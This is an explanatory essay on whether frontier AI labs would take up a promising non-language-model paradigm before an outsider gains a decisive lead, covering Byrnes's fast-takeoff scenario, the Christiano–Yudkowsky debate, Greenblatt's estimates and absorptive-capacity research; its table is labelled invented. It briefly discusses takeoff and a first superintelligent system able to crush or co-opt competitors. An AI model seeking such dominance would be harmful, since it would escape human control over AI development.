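# Would frontier AI labs take over a promising new paradigm before outsiders could exploit it?

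## What counts as a new paradigm, an outsider and absorption

The most capable general AI models come from a handful of companies known as frontier labs, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These labs control very large computing resources, and their models share a basic design, the large language model. Some researchers think another design will eventually overtake it. A few of them fear that a small group outside the frontier labs will find that design first and pull far ahead before anyone else can react. The usual reply is that rich and watchful labs would see the early evidence and hire the group, buy its company or copy its work.

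Most of this disagreement is about markets, secrecy and how large companies behave, but some of it comes from using words such as "absorption" loosely. A lab can own shares in a start-up, read everything it publishes and borrow one of its techniques, and still be unable to do what the start-up does.

### How today's leading models are made

A language model is a neural network, which is made of many simple units arranged in layers, with a number called a weight on each connection between them. The weights hold what the model has learned. Almost all leading models use a kind of neural network called the transformer. Its distinguishing part is attention, a mechanism that determines which other words in a passage matter most to the meaning of each word.

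The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts, describes the two main stages of training. In pretraining, developers feed the network an immense amount of text, often with images and sound, and the network repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). After each prediction, an algorithm adjusts the network's weights slightly to make the correct token more likely. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

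In post-training, developers then refine the model with worked examples and with reinforcement learning, which rewards the outputs they want and penalises the others. The reward can be based on people's preferences between answers or, for mathematics and code, on an automatic check of whether the answer is right. Labs have used reinforcement learning heavily to build reasoning systems, which write out intermediate steps before they answer.

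Researchers measure compute, the calculations behind AI systems, in floating-point operations (FLOP). Larger training runs account for most of the past decade's progress. The largest runs probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, and building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. An outsider who wants to beat the labs at their own method needs that much money, but another method might cost a very different amount.

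### The main alternatives

Universities, frontier labs and neolabs are all working on alternatives. Neolabs are research-led start-ups, often founded by former frontier lab staff, that bet on one technical approach. Radical Ventures, an investment firm, has published useful short descriptions of most of the approaches, though it has a financial stake in several neolabs.

A world model predicts how an environment will change, so that a system can compare the likely results of several actions before taking one. Some world models generate the future as video. Others, called joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPA), predict a compact summary of what comes next rather than its pixels, as *LeWorldModel* (2026) explains. The survey *World Models* (2026) gives the example of V-JEPA 2, whose developers pretrained it on over a million hours of internet video and then added fewer than 62 hours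 of robot video. It could then plan movements for robot arms without training on the specific task. Goldman (2026), in *Why the AI field's biggest names are betting billions on 'world models'*, reports that training a model to simulate the real world takes far more computing power than training a language model.

Brain-like AI would use learning algorithms similar to those of the human brain, whether researchers copy them or reinvent them. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, takes the cortex, the brain's outer layer, as proof that a powerful algorithm like this exists, since one fairly uniform structure learns everything from language to running a company. Nobody knows how the algorithm works, but Byrnes guesses that a single gaming graphics card would be enough to train a human-level system. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion gives a higher estimate, perhaps 3 × 10²³ FLOP for a human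 lifetime of brain activity. That is about 1/300 of the compute used in the largest training runs of 2025, and the commenter estimated that it would cost about $200,000. Both numbers are guesses, but if either is near the truth, the labs' advantage in compute would matter much less.

Reinforcement learning from experience would not need the human text that today's models depend on. David Silver, a key contributor to DeepMind's game-playing systems AlphaGo and AlphaZero, founded the London start-up Ineffable Intelligence to build agents that learn by trial and error in simulated environments. He told City AM that human data is "a kind of fossil fuel" (*Former Deepmind star lands $1.1bn backing for AI startup*). The approach worked for Go because the rules provide a perfect simulator and a clear winner, but most real-world problems have neither.

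Continual learning addresses a different limit, which is that developers freeze a language model's weights when training ends. With continual learning, the weights would keep changing as the model is used. The difficulty is taking in new experience without overwriting old knowledge. Jerry Tworek, who worked on OpenAI's reasoning models, complains in The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher says current AI models can't learn from mistakes* that a model has no good way to update what it knows after a failure.

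An energy-based model scores complete candidate answers by how well they fit a set of constraints, and answers a question by searching for the candidate with the best score. Its supporters expect it to suit problems whose solutions must be verifiable. A text diffusion model also produces a whole block of text at once, rather than one token at a time, and refines it over several passes, which could make it much faster.

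These programmes overlap. World models are central to Silver's plan, and he wants his agents to keep adapting for months or years, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round to build superintelligence*.

### How new a new paradigm has to be

A paradigm is a basic way of building AI, including its learning method, data and training task. Brain-like AI would change the learning method. Silver's approach replaces the data, and world models change both the data and the task. Text diffusion is a marginal case because it changes the training task but keeps the text, the chips and most of the engineering. A lab could therefore adopt it with its existing staff, which would be weak evidence of how labs respond to a clearly new paradigm.

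Alexander (2026), in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, asks how far back a new paradigm's last common ancestor with today's models lies. Neural networks date from the 1950s, modern deep learning from about 2010, the transformer from 2017, chatbots trained with human feedback from 2022 and written-out reasoning from 2024. Labs would already have most of the skills they need for a design that branches off just before the transformer. They would bring little besides money, chips and good engineers to one that shared only the neural network of the 1950s. Alexander thinks the next paradigm will probably still be deep learning.

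People also use "paradigm" for much smaller changes. Tworek calls reasoning models a "new paradigm" of scaling in his resignation note, reproduced in NDTV Profit's *'Hard To Do At OpenAI'*. These models are transformers with more reinforcement learning, and a frontier lab built them. Anyone who counts such steps as new paradigms will find that labs produce most of them, and will think the labs safer from surprise than the evidence warrants.

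### Outsiders, promise, absorption and exploitation

An outsider is a person, university group, start-up or company that is not a frontier lab when it makes the discovery. Outsiders can be well funded and well known. Investors value Ineffable at $5 billion, and *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026) reports that it has hired DeepMind veterans. Mint's *These billion-dollar AI startups have no products, no revenue & eager investors* reports that Flapping Airplanes raised $180 million in January 2026 without a product.

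"Promising" is the hardest of the terms to define. Here, a paradigm counts as promising once it has produced a result that a well-informed sceptic can check and cannot easily explain away. An example would be a small system that learns a task from far less data than a transformer needs and improves steadily as it grows. Defining "promising" as "will turn out to work" would make such paradigms impossible to recognise in advance, while "already beats language models" would cover only paradigms that nobody could miss.

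The labs can make use of this stage only if it lasts a while, and Byrnes doubts that it will. He thinks that once brain-like AI does anything impressive, reaching superintelligence (AI that far outdoes people in nearly every field) will take perhaps 0 to 30 more person-years of work. Thirty people could do even the upper end of that in a year.

A frontier lab has absorbed an outside paradigm when its own staff can reproduce and extend the discoverer's results without help, and the lab has committed compute and people to the paradigm on the scale of its main projects. The lab may acquire the expertise by hiring, buying, licensing or copying.

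An outsider exploits a new paradigm by turning the discovery into a decisive lead in capability, one that rivals cannot close before it matters. A celebrated paper or a profitable product does not count as exploitation by itself.

Two periods begin with the first evidence for a paradigm: take-up time, which ends when a frontier lab operates the paradigm at scale, and exploitation time, which ends when the discoverer holds a decisive lead. Those who trust the labs to react claim that take-up time is shorter than exploitation time.

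### Funding, watching and borrowing

Investment in an outsider is easy to mistake for absorption. Google, which owns DeepMind, joined Ineffable's $1.1 billion funding round, and in June 2026 Google Cloud became the start-up's infrastructure partner, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*. GV, the venture arm of Google's parent company, has also backed Flapping Airplanes twice, most recently in a $1 billion round that Ámbito's *Neolabs* describes. Owning shares in a start-up or renting it computers does not by itself enable Google to reproduce its research or understand how its programs work, though such ties may shorten take-up time by bringing early news and making a later purchase easier.

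Meta is in nearly the reverse position with AMI Labs, the world-model start-up of its former chief AI scientist Yann LeCun. Meta did not invest but is likely to become a partner, according to The Decoder's *Investors bet $1 billion on Yann LeCun's vision for AI beyond LLMs*. If Meta's engineers learned to run and extend the method themselves through that partnership, it would come closer to absorption than any shareholding would.

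Watching a new paradigm takes fewer resources than pursuing it, but also achieves less. Alexander imagines that labs have various proposals for new paradigms "already lying around" and would try them if language models stopped improving with scale. He expects that labs will not risk pursuing them until then. A lab whose researchers have read and understood a proposal has not started work on it, though it will start faster than a lab that has never heard of it.

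Borrowing a component is harder to judge, because the lab ends up running something an outsider invented. Suppose it replaces some of a language model's attention layers with a new type of layer, as builders of hybrid models do with state-space layers. The model still learns by predicting text and then from rewards, so the lab has adopted only a component, which does not count as absorption. Experience with rival architectures fits this reading. A participant in the LessWrong discussion of *Foom and Doom 1* lists several, including Mamba and RWKV, that match the transformer without substantially beating it. Another suggests calling a language model with additions and tweaks "LLM++".

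Some hybrid systems are an exception. A critic in the Alignment Forum discussion of *Foom and Doom 1* points out that developers might mix a new paradigm with language models. If a lab added a brain-like learning rule to a language model and most of the new capability came from the rule, the lab would have absorbed the paradigm, whatever it called the product. Engineers can test this by removing the rule and measuring how much of the gain disappears.

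### When a lab buys a team and shelves its work

In this case the lab owns the code, employs the people who wrote it, and may even know how to use the method well. But it hasn't put serious resources into the method, so this again doesn't count as absorption, although the team can no longer exploit its discovery.

Investors would count the case differently. In Radical Ventures' middle scenario for a neolab, a frontier lab or other large company absorbs the start-up's talent and intellectual property. The scenario doesn't specify what the buyer does with them. For anyone worried about a sudden advance, the important question is whether the buyer uses the idea. If it doesn't, another group still can, because published results stay public and employees can resign.

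### When staff leave with an idea the lab had declined

Tworek comes close to this case. He left OpenAI in January 2026, after almost seven years, to pursue research that he said was hard to do there. His company, Core Automation, is looking for learning algorithms that go beyond pretraining and reinforcement learning, and for designs that scale better than transformers, according to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek launches Core Automation*. He blames the difficulty on fierce competition and rigid organisation charts, and says all the major labs are optimising the same technology, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's former top researcher says Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled*. He had just left OpenAI when he gave this account, and it concerns a kind of research rather than a specific proposal that OpenAI turned down.

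Under the definitions, a company like his is an outsider and the lab has absorbed nothing. An idea that a lab declined to test becomes a discovery only when the first evidence for it appears. If the founders have left by then, an outsider made the discovery. If they were still employees, the lab made it, and the question of outsiders would not arise, although the founders could be just as far ahead.

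Silver's departure shows why the definition of absorption requires serious resources as well as working command. DeepMind had years of experience with reinforcement learning before he left at the end of 2025. If working command were enough, one could say that DeepMind had absorbed Ineffable's basic approach before Ineffable existed. With the resource requirement, the answer depends on whether DeepMind backs learning without human text on a large scale, and on whether Ineffable finds something that DeepMind's staff do not already know. Such cases are common. Radical Ventures counts more than 40 neolab founders from DeepMind alone, more than from the other three frontier labs combined.

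### When the start-up becomes a frontier lab

OpenAI began in 2015 as a small research group, later staked its future on scaling up the transformer when few people thought that would work, and is now a frontier lab. Someone who looks only at who has the paradigm at the end will always find a frontier lab, because a group that trains the most capable models on very large amounts of computing power is a frontier lab by definition. The claim that labs end up with every important paradigm could then never be false, even if Byrnes's small team succeeded and then bought the computers.

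Whether a discoverer counts as an outsider therefore has to be judged at the date of the discovery. On that basis, OpenAI was an outsider that escaped absorption. Anthropic is weaker evidence because its founders left OpenAI in 2021 with the same belief in scaling. Its case shows that a new team can reach the frontier with a method the incumbents already use.

Whether OpenAI exploited its bet is a separate question. It gained a large lead with ChatGPT, but the lead was not decisive, and Google caught up. Tworek attributes this to mistakes at OpenAI. If that is right, a more careful company might have kept the lead longer.

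Whether the established labs took over the paradigm depends on what "taking over" means. They failed if it means keeping the newcomer from becoming a major independent competitor, but succeeded if it means running the method at scale before the newcomer's lead became impossible to close. The second meaning is the relevant one for the fear of a sudden advance that rivals can't match.

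## The fear of an outsider's advance and the market reply to it

Both sides can accept that a better paradigm than today's exists. They disagree about how much warning the first evidence for it would give, and whether anyone with money would act on it in time. Steven Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI and how to make it safe, has quantified the fear of an outsider's advance. The market reply draws on several writers, most of whom were answering slightly different questions.

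### Byrnes's scenario

Ten or twenty years ago, people who worried about AI often discussed "foom", a scenario in which a small team's system goes from unimpressive to superintelligent in days, weeks or perhaps months, on very little hardware. Eliezer Yudkowsky was the most prominent person arguing that this would happen. Byrnes admits in *Foom & Doom 1* that most AI safety researchers now think it extremely unlikely or already disproved, but he still expects something close to it. In the older versions, the system became superintelligent by improving itself, whereas Byrnes thinks human developers could do the remaining work on their own because there would be so little of it.

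Byrnes also expresses his guess about a single gaming graphics card as a ratio of 1,000 times less compute than developers used to train language models in 2022. His reference point is GPT-4, which took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the new system would take about 2 × 10²² FLOP. Training on one card might take many months, but Byrnes expects researchers to use something like ten H100s, which are powerful data-centre chips, and to get from scratch to adult human level in a couple of weeks. Ten H100s are still cheap, and so common that governments could hardly keep track of them.

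Byrnes's estimate of the labour is just as modest, at 0 to 30 person-years between the first impressive result and superintelligence. *AI 2027*, a forecast in which language models keep improving until they reach superintelligence, puts the same gap at millions of person-years. Byrnes allows at most two years between "seemingly irrelevant" and superintelligence. He doesn't rule out zero, because a single training run might pass both points within the same week.

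Outsiders might see no product in that time. A team that needs so little compute has no urgent need for revenue or investors, and its engineers would gain more by improving the system than by preparing it for customers. Byrnes therefore expects superintelligence to arrive in a world much like today's, and expects the first such system to be able to crush or co-opt all its competition.

These figures are guesses, and Byrnes presents them that way. He doesn't defend the compute estimate in the essay, and he puts the paradigm's arrival anywhere from 5 to 25 years away. The person-years and the calendar time are the important figures for whether the labs could react, and they rest on an argument about how such a system would learn.

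### Why the system would look unimpressive until late

A language model gains a lot of ability quickly by copying human text. Byrnes thinks it then levels off at roughly what people already know. The public therefore has years to see models that are useful but visibly short of human level. A brain-like system would have no such stage, because it would have to work out for itself most of what a language model can copy.

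People also learn from one another, but Byrnes distinguishes this from how language models learn in pretraining. He imagines a woman who hears a remark she doesn't understand. She asks what it means, whereas pretraining, roughly speaking, makes a language model repeat the remark whenever the same situation comes up. He also points to the children who created Nicaraguan Sign Language after growing up without a grammatical language to copy.

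Byrnes uses AlphaZero as his model for what would happen next. This DeepMind program learned Go by playing against itself, without studying human games. Getting such a program to a skilled player's level takes a lot of work, but getting it from there to far beyond any player takes very little more. Byrnes expects the same pattern with a brain-like system, because anything that could stop it from becoming superintelligent would already have stopped it from using language or doing useful intellectual work. Developers could then make it larger and faster, and run many copies that pool what they learn.

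Language models make the early stage look even worse, because a new paradigm will attract little money or attention until it can do something language models can't. Byrnes thinks that shortly before superintelligence, the new paradigm will probably have a status like that of probabilistic programming today. That branch of AI has enthusiasts, a few benchmark wins and some niche commercial uses, but most people in AI ignore it.

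His two-year figure is short partly because he starts counting only when the paradigm is doing work that language models can't, or when many people believe it leads to human-level AI. A paradigm can count as promising well before that, on evidence that wouldn't interest any customer.

Byrnes also expects a long period of toy models before his threshold, with researchers posting papers and code online and making the algorithms run well on ordinary chips. So the labs might have years of public evidence even in his scenario. But that evidence would resemble the evidence for dozens of existing theories of the cortex, so a lab could notice it without having a good reason to be convinced by it. Some of those existing theories have supporting simulations, though these are only toy models with no practical use.

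### Christiano's argument from investment

The economic case against a sudden advance is older than Byrnes's essay. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build than the technology itself, so somebody will build the worse version first. A slightly worse version of an extremely powerful AI would still transform the world, and investors would pay for it.

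Yudkowsky went through Christiano's essay passage by passage in September 2021 and then debated him online. MIRI (2021), the research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, published the transcript that November. One of the passages the two argued over contains the central step of Christiano's argument. If a project can raise a sum X to train an AI able to take over the world, he reasons, then six months earlier it would almost certainly have been worth raising X/2 to train an AI that merely transformed the world, to gain six months of enormous profits.

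The same reasoning applies to whoever raised X/2, and to the investor before that. Repeating it implies a long series of projects, each somewhat larger and more capable than the last. A poorly funded team with a much better idea would find it hard to overtake them, because somebody richer would already have been profiting from a cruder form of the idea. According to Byrnes, Christiano has counted Yudkowsky's old expectation that a small group would build real AI as a reason to doubt Yudkowsky's judgement.

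Christiano proposed testing this view by whether world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. He isn't certain that it will, and gives a fast takeoff about one chance in three, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

Human evolution is a difficult case for his view, since fairly small changes to an ape's brain led to an enormous change in what the animal could do. He answers that evolution wasn't selecting apes for usefulness, while AI developers will be trying to make their systems useful. He also thinks that technologies have seldom depended on one secret ingredient, and that AI applications so far have depended relatively little on key insights.

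Yudkowsky objects that a forerunner with 95% of the technology may have far less than 10% of the effect. No cryptocurrency with most of Bitcoin's ideas was handling a tenth as many transactions a year earlier. His cleaner example is nuclear fission, where a tiny change in design has an abrupt result. A reactor's multiplication factor is the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. Over 10,000 generations, a chain reaction shrinks to about 1/22,000 of its starting size if the factor is 0.999, and grows about 22,000-fold if it is 1.001.

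Yudkowsky also doubts that half-finished AI would earn the profits that Christiano's investor is counting on. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day is worth little when approval takes far longer than design. A cruder version may also exist without producing a result exciting enough to persuade a board to spend $100 million. Yudkowsky grants that somebody might make money for six months from, say, a superhuman translator, but he thinks the outcome would be the same.

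Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagreed about AlphaGo, which Yudkowsky saw as a case of a small amount of new technology breaking the trend in a field. In a later discussion with Yudkowsky and Cotra, Christiano answered that fast progress at Go was possible because there had been extremely little investment in it.

Christiano's argument is strongest for approaches that several well-funded groups are already pursuing, and weaker for one that they have all set aside. AI as a whole attracts huge sums, but a learning algorithm that nobody funds could still be as neglected as Go once was.

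Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies with extreme profit potential. His exceptions include Bitcoin, wheels on suitcases and the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025. He adds that nobody has proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture in mathematics, despite a $1 million prize. The suitcase and the bat show that a simple idea can go unnoticed for decades, but nobody was spending billions to look for either one. His example of the cortex is better, because researchers have spent decades and billions of dollars trying to work out its algorithm and still don't know it.

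Byrnes also asks Christiano what would slow progress enough to make it gradual. The obstacle would have to let the paradigm do impressive things but keep it short of superintelligence, even after hundreds of person-years of work. Byrnes can't think of such an obstacle. If developers did get stuck, he expects they would find the missing tricks in the 100,000 or so papers that neuroscientists have already written about the brain.

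### Weaker versions on bigger computers

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, suggested an obstacle in a comment under *Foom & Doom 1*. He expects the first working version of a new paradigm to be very inefficient. It might need 1,000 times the compute of a human lifetime to match top experts, while already beating them at some specific tasks. Removing that inefficiency would take time, so he thinks someone with a far bigger cluster would train a system that automates large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card.

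A human lifetime takes an estimated 3 × 10²³ FLOP. A thousand times that is 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, somewhat more than the 10²⁶ that the largest training runs probably passed in 2025. If the first version to do anything remarkable needed that much compute, almost no one except a frontier lab could build it. A discoverer would have to go to a company with a large cluster, and the company would learn about the discovery in the process.

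Greenblatt isn't persuaded that a simple core means quick development. He says the core of a modern language model would fit in a 30-page guide, yet getting from that core to today's systems took many years of research. He also expects developers to combine any new learning method with imitation of human data, because the combination would produce useful results earlier. Those early results would be weaker, so the advance would be spread over a longer period.

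Greenblatt uses Go to check the claim that progress past human level is quick. Between hours 15 and 40 of one training run, a version of AlphaGo Zero went from about the level of the world's thousandth-best player to somewhat above the best, with less than a threefold increase in compute. He thinks a single run makes progress look too fast, partly because the final version used a larger network and trained for much longer. Allowing for this, he estimates that each tenfold increase in compute bought 2 to 4 standard deviations of skill, measured across human players. Going from a skilled player to a strongly superhuman one, about 5.5 standard deviations, would then take 30 to 300 times more compute.

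For AI systems that match top humans in general, he expects only about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase. At that rate, the same climb would take nearly 40,000 times more compute, leaving others plenty of time to notice. But the rate is based on experience with current methods, and Byrnes argues that the next paradigm would have a different rate.

In the same discussion, Greenblatt gives about a 3% chance that a small team with less computing power than 32 H100s takes a system from unimpressive to superintelligent in under two weeks, before a better-resourced group builds powerful AI. This is a much narrower event than Byrnes's scenario, which allows up to two years, so the 3% is not an estimate for that whole scenario. Greenblatt also treats the massive investment in AI, which the old small-team picture gave no reason to expect, as about two-to-one evidence against that picture,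 enough to lower a 50% probability to 33%.

Byrnes replied to part of this. He thinks adding imitation would hold a brain-like system back, just as a reflex to repeat overheard remarks would make a person worse at understanding them. Such a hybrid might well be no better than a language model. If so, it wouldn't count against his view, because the short interval he predicts begins only when the new paradigm does things that language models can't.

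He compared language models to the Go programs that came before AlphaGo, which played quite well until a different method overtook them. Greenblatt answered that this comparison fits his own view better. It implies that language models will automate much of human work first, and that the new paradigm will then need a year or two and vast computing resources to outperform the best people.

Another commenter doubted that the brain's algorithm works only when complete. Evolution proceeds by small changes, so each component must have been useful when it appeared. If the brain relies on, say, 20 innovations, a few of them might be enough for a first impressive system, and finding the rest could still take a lot of work. A third participant replied that engineers wouldn't necessarily find the parts in evolution's order. Someone who copies a modern steam engine piece by piece may have nothing that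 runs until the last piece is in place.

Nobody knows which of these descriptions fits the cortex. Greenblatt's argument is the most directly relevant to outsiders, though, because it describes an advantage for the labs that doesn't depend on their judgement. If early versions need a huge cluster, the labs can be slow to recognise them without losing out to outsiders, but they lose that protection if the algorithm is efficient from the start.

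### Alexander's argument from ready hardware

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Alexander argues against people who think advanced AI is far off because it needs a new paradigm. He estimates the wait for one with Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted for a time t will probably last about as long again. In the law's usual form, the chance of lasting a further time x is t/(t + x). The median wait is therefore t, and there is a one-in-four chance that the wait is shorter than t/3. The transformer is nine years old, so the next advance of that size has a 25% chance of arriving within three years. An advance as large as deep learning, which is now 16 years old, has the same chance of arriving within about five years.

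Alexander next asks how long the labs would take to use a new paradigm. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, but developers spent most of that time scaling up, and the large clusters now exist. He concludes that "any frontier lab willing to bet on it" could quickly supply enough compute to train a model the size of a human brain. If language models stopped improving, he expects only a few months of confusion before progress resumes at the old rate.

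The hardware argument is convincing as far as it goes, because a lab that wants to run a new method no longer has to build its first giant data centre. The main difficulty is the word "willing", since he also thinks labs won't risk new paradigms while language models keep improving with scale. The labs' past decisions can test that view. If he is right, labs will have the hardware to use a discovery an outsider makes during that time, but they won't be interested in it. His forecast applies to when the labs need a replacement for language models, and Byrnes's small team has no reason to wait until then.

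### What "efficient" can mean for research

The reply often rests on a comparison between AI research and financial markets. A market is efficient if prices already reflect the available information, so nobody can reliably beat it by studying that information. AI research would be efficient in the same sense if the labs had already taken up every idea worth having.

Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz (1980), in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, showed that no market can fully meet this standard when information is costly. If prices reflected all information, traders could learn everything from the price, so nobody would pay to search. Prices would then contain no information, and searching would become profitable again. In their model's equilibrium, prices reveal only part of what informed traders know, and those traders earn just enough extra to cover the cost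 of finding it out.

Labs likewise have to put in work to investigate an unfashionable idea. They have to read the papers, rebuild the system and test it at a larger size. If labs had already checked everything, they would find nothing by checking further and would stop. Unchecked ideas would then pile up until checking was worthwhile again. So there should always be some good ideas that no lab has examined.

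The prize for a new paradigm is so large that even very unlikely ideas can be worth checking. If a check cost $5 million and the prize were worth $1 trillion, the check would be worth making at any probability above 1 in 200,000. Cost alone would be unlikely to stop a lab from checking dozens of theories of the cortex, but a shortage of researchers able to do the work might, as might a settled belief that the chance of success is zero.

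The comparison with markets fails here. A trader who spots an underpriced share can buy it, which moves the price towards the share's true value. A researcher who thinks the labs are neglecting a paradigm can publish or persuade investors to fund a start-up, but neither obliges a lab to change its plans.

An industry can be poor at finding new ideas and still copy them quickly once somebody has shown that they work. Byrnes's suitcases are an example of an idea being found slowly. The hope that labs would absorb a new paradigm requires only that they react quickly, which is easier to believe than that they would find it first. But the evidence would have to become convincing before the discoverer had won.

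### The premises and the inequality

Put together, the reply needs five things to be true:

1. Frontier labs understand the alternatives to their own paradigm well enough to recognise progress in them.
2. Early evidence for an outside paradigm reaches the labs.
3. The people who control the labs' budgets believe the evidence.
4. The labs can obtain working command of the paradigm by hiring, buying, licensing or copying.
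5. The outsider cannot reach a decisive lead before a lab has done all this and is running the paradigm at scale.

The writers above support different parts of the list. Christiano gives a reason for companies to pay for early versions, Alexander thinks the labs already know the main proposals and have the hardware, and Greenblatt gives a reason to think an outsider couldn't finish alone. Byrnes's scenario most weakens belief and the assumption that the outsider can't finish first, but in it the labs can still read everything the outsider publishes.

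The requirement that the outsider not finish first is a claim about time, and it can take the form of an inequality:

**notice + believe + obtain + scale < exploitation time**

The left side is take-up time, which has four stages. A lab has to learn that the evidence exists, decide that it justifies a major commitment, gain the ability to reproduce and extend the work, and get the method running on a large cluster. Understanding shortens all four stages, so it has no separate term. Time on both sides starts at the first evidence, even if only the discoverer has seen it.

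The numbers in the following table are invented, and serve only to show how the inequality behaves. All are in months.

| Invented case | Notice | Believe | Obtain | Scale | Take-up time | Exploitation time | Who is first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open research, slow discoverer | 3 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 16 | 24 | Lab, by 8 months |
| Open research, fast discoverer | 3 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 16 | 6 | Outsider, by 10 months |
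| A further 12 months of secrecy, slow discoverer | 15 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 28 | 24 | Outsider, by 4 months |

Better judgement alone wouldn't let the lab beat the fast discoverer. Even if the lab noticed and believed the evidence at once, it would need seven months to obtain and scale the method, and the outsider needs six. It could win only if it had already done much of the work. Against the slow discoverer, the lab could still win after a year of secrecy, but only if it made up its mind in less than two months.

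Adding the stages together somewhat overstates the delay, because a lab can start copying a method while its managers are still arguing about it. Having several labs also makes it more likely that at least one will beat the outsider, though this helps much less if they all share the same doubts.

If a lab copies the discovery, the discoverer can keep working, so the lab has to complete all four stages. Hiring the whole team or buying the company stops the discoverer's progress as soon as the deal closes. In the open cases above, the deal would close after 13 months, compared with 16 months for copying, but this is still too late to stop the fast discoverer. With a year of secrecy, the deal would close after 25 months, one month after the slow discoverer had won.

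Byrnes's upper limit of two years matches the slow discoverer's exploitation time only if the first checkable evidence appears at his threshold of relevance. If toy models provide it a year earlier, the exploitation time is 36 months, and even the lab that faced a year of secrecy arrives in time. At his lower limit, a single training run takes the system from irrelevance to superintelligence. Labs could not then realistically take up the paradigm in time unless they could recognise it from earlier and much weaker evidence.

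### Holding the paradigm and advancing gradually

If the inequality holds, a frontier lab will be running the paradigm before an outsider's lead becomes decisive, but that doesn't mean AI will then advance gradually. Christiano was arguing for gradual progress, so people who borrow his reasoning to show that a lab would end up with the paradigm can easily assume they have also shown that progress will be gradual.

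Yudkowsky's examples of sudden progress in Yudkowsky and Christiano include AlphaGo and AlphaFold 2, the protein-structure system, both of which came from DeepMind. He attributes AlphaFold 2's success partly to DeepMind being the only group that knew how to combine so many existing pieces. If these were jumps, they show that sudden progress can happen inside a frontier lab, with no outsider to absorb or beat.

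Greenblatt also separates the question of who would make the advance from how sudden it would be. Besides his 3% for the small team, he gives about a 10% chance to a sudden jump worth at least two years of ordinary AI progress before AI can fully automate AI research, without specifying who would make it. His reasons on the two questions could also be right or wrong independently. He expects early versions to need large clusters, which is a reason to think a lab would hold the paradigm. He expects a fairly gradual advance because those versions would be weak and would improve in steps.

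Absorption might even make a jump larger. If Byrnes's figure of 2 × 10²² FLOP were correct, a lab able to use 10²⁶ FLOP would have about 5,000 times the compute needed to train one human-level system. It could train much larger versions, or run thousands of experiments where the discoverer could run only a few. Alexander's point about ready hardware supports the same conclusion, because a cluster that lets a lab catch up quickly also lets it move ahead quickly. Rival labs and governments might get no more warning than they would in Byrnes's scenario, although they would already be watching the company responsible.

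## What frontier labs already work on besides language models

The market reply assumes that frontier labs know the alternatives to language models well enough to recognise progress in them. Judging whether a published result matters takes experience in the field, which people gain mostly by doing research in it.

### Why firms need their own research to judge other people's

In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) define the term as a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, take it in and put it to commercial use. They argue that this ability depends largely on what the firm already knows. In one of their examples, students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned another language, LISP, much more effectively than beginners, partly because they understood the concepts better.

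A firm also needs someone who can follow an outside field and explain it to colleagues, who need some background of their own to understand the explanation. If they all share the same background, they will talk easily among themselves but may have trouble learning from anyone else. Cohen and Levinthal warn that a firm can also lose variety by getting steadily better at what it already does. Frontier labs run this risk when they move more researchers onto language models.

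In the worst case, which Cohen and Levinthal call "lockout", a firm stops investing in a fast-moving field and never gets back in, though each of its decisions may have been reasonable. It no longer understands the signs of progress, so it keeps its low opinion of the field. Catching up also gets more expensive, because each advance builds on earlier ones.

Hiring solves only part of the problem. New staff have to learn how the firm works, and they need colleagues who already know enough to use their expertise. Cohen and Levinthal cite research that found new technical staff took a long time to integrate fully. Such delays would slow an AI lab's adoption of a new paradigm even after it had hired the discoverers.

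Cohen and Levinthal couldn't measure absorptive capacity directly, so they tested a consequence of it. If firms do research partly to understand other people's work, they should spend more on research where outside knowledge is useful but hard to learn. Cohen and Levinthal combined 1975 to 1977 spending figures for 1,719 business units of 318 American firms with a survey in which research managers rated, on a seven-point scale, how relevant 11 sciences were to technical progress in their industry. They assumed that firms find it harder to learn from basic sciences such as physics than from applied ones such as metallurgy, because basic researchers don't aim their work at a firm's needs.

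The results mostly fitted the theory. In one version of the analysis, research spending was higher by about 0.19% of sales for each extra point of relevance for a basic science, and lower by about 0.08% of sales for each extra point for an applied science. In chemicals and electrical equipment, firms also appeared to spend more on research where their results leaked more easily to competitors. Economists had usually expected leaks to discourage research, since rivals benefit from it for free. Cohen and Levinthal argue that leaks also give each firm more to learn, and so more reason to employ people who can learn it.

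The study's evidence consists of correlations in spending by manufacturers half a century ago, with no direct observations of firms recognising or missing a discovery. It gives good reason to think that firms pay for the ability to learn from others, but it doesn't show whether five researchers in an unfashionable field would be enough for a lab or whether it would need fifty.

### Google DeepMind's simulated worlds

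Google DeepMind has worked on world models. Its Genie models generate an interactive world as video, frame by frame, in response to the user's movements. Genie 2 could keep a scene consistent for up to 60 seconds, though most of DeepMind's examples lasted only 10 to 20, according to Engadget's *Google DeepMind's Genie 2 can generate interactive 3D worlds* (2024). At the time, DeepMind saw the model mainly as a tool for training and testing other AI agents.

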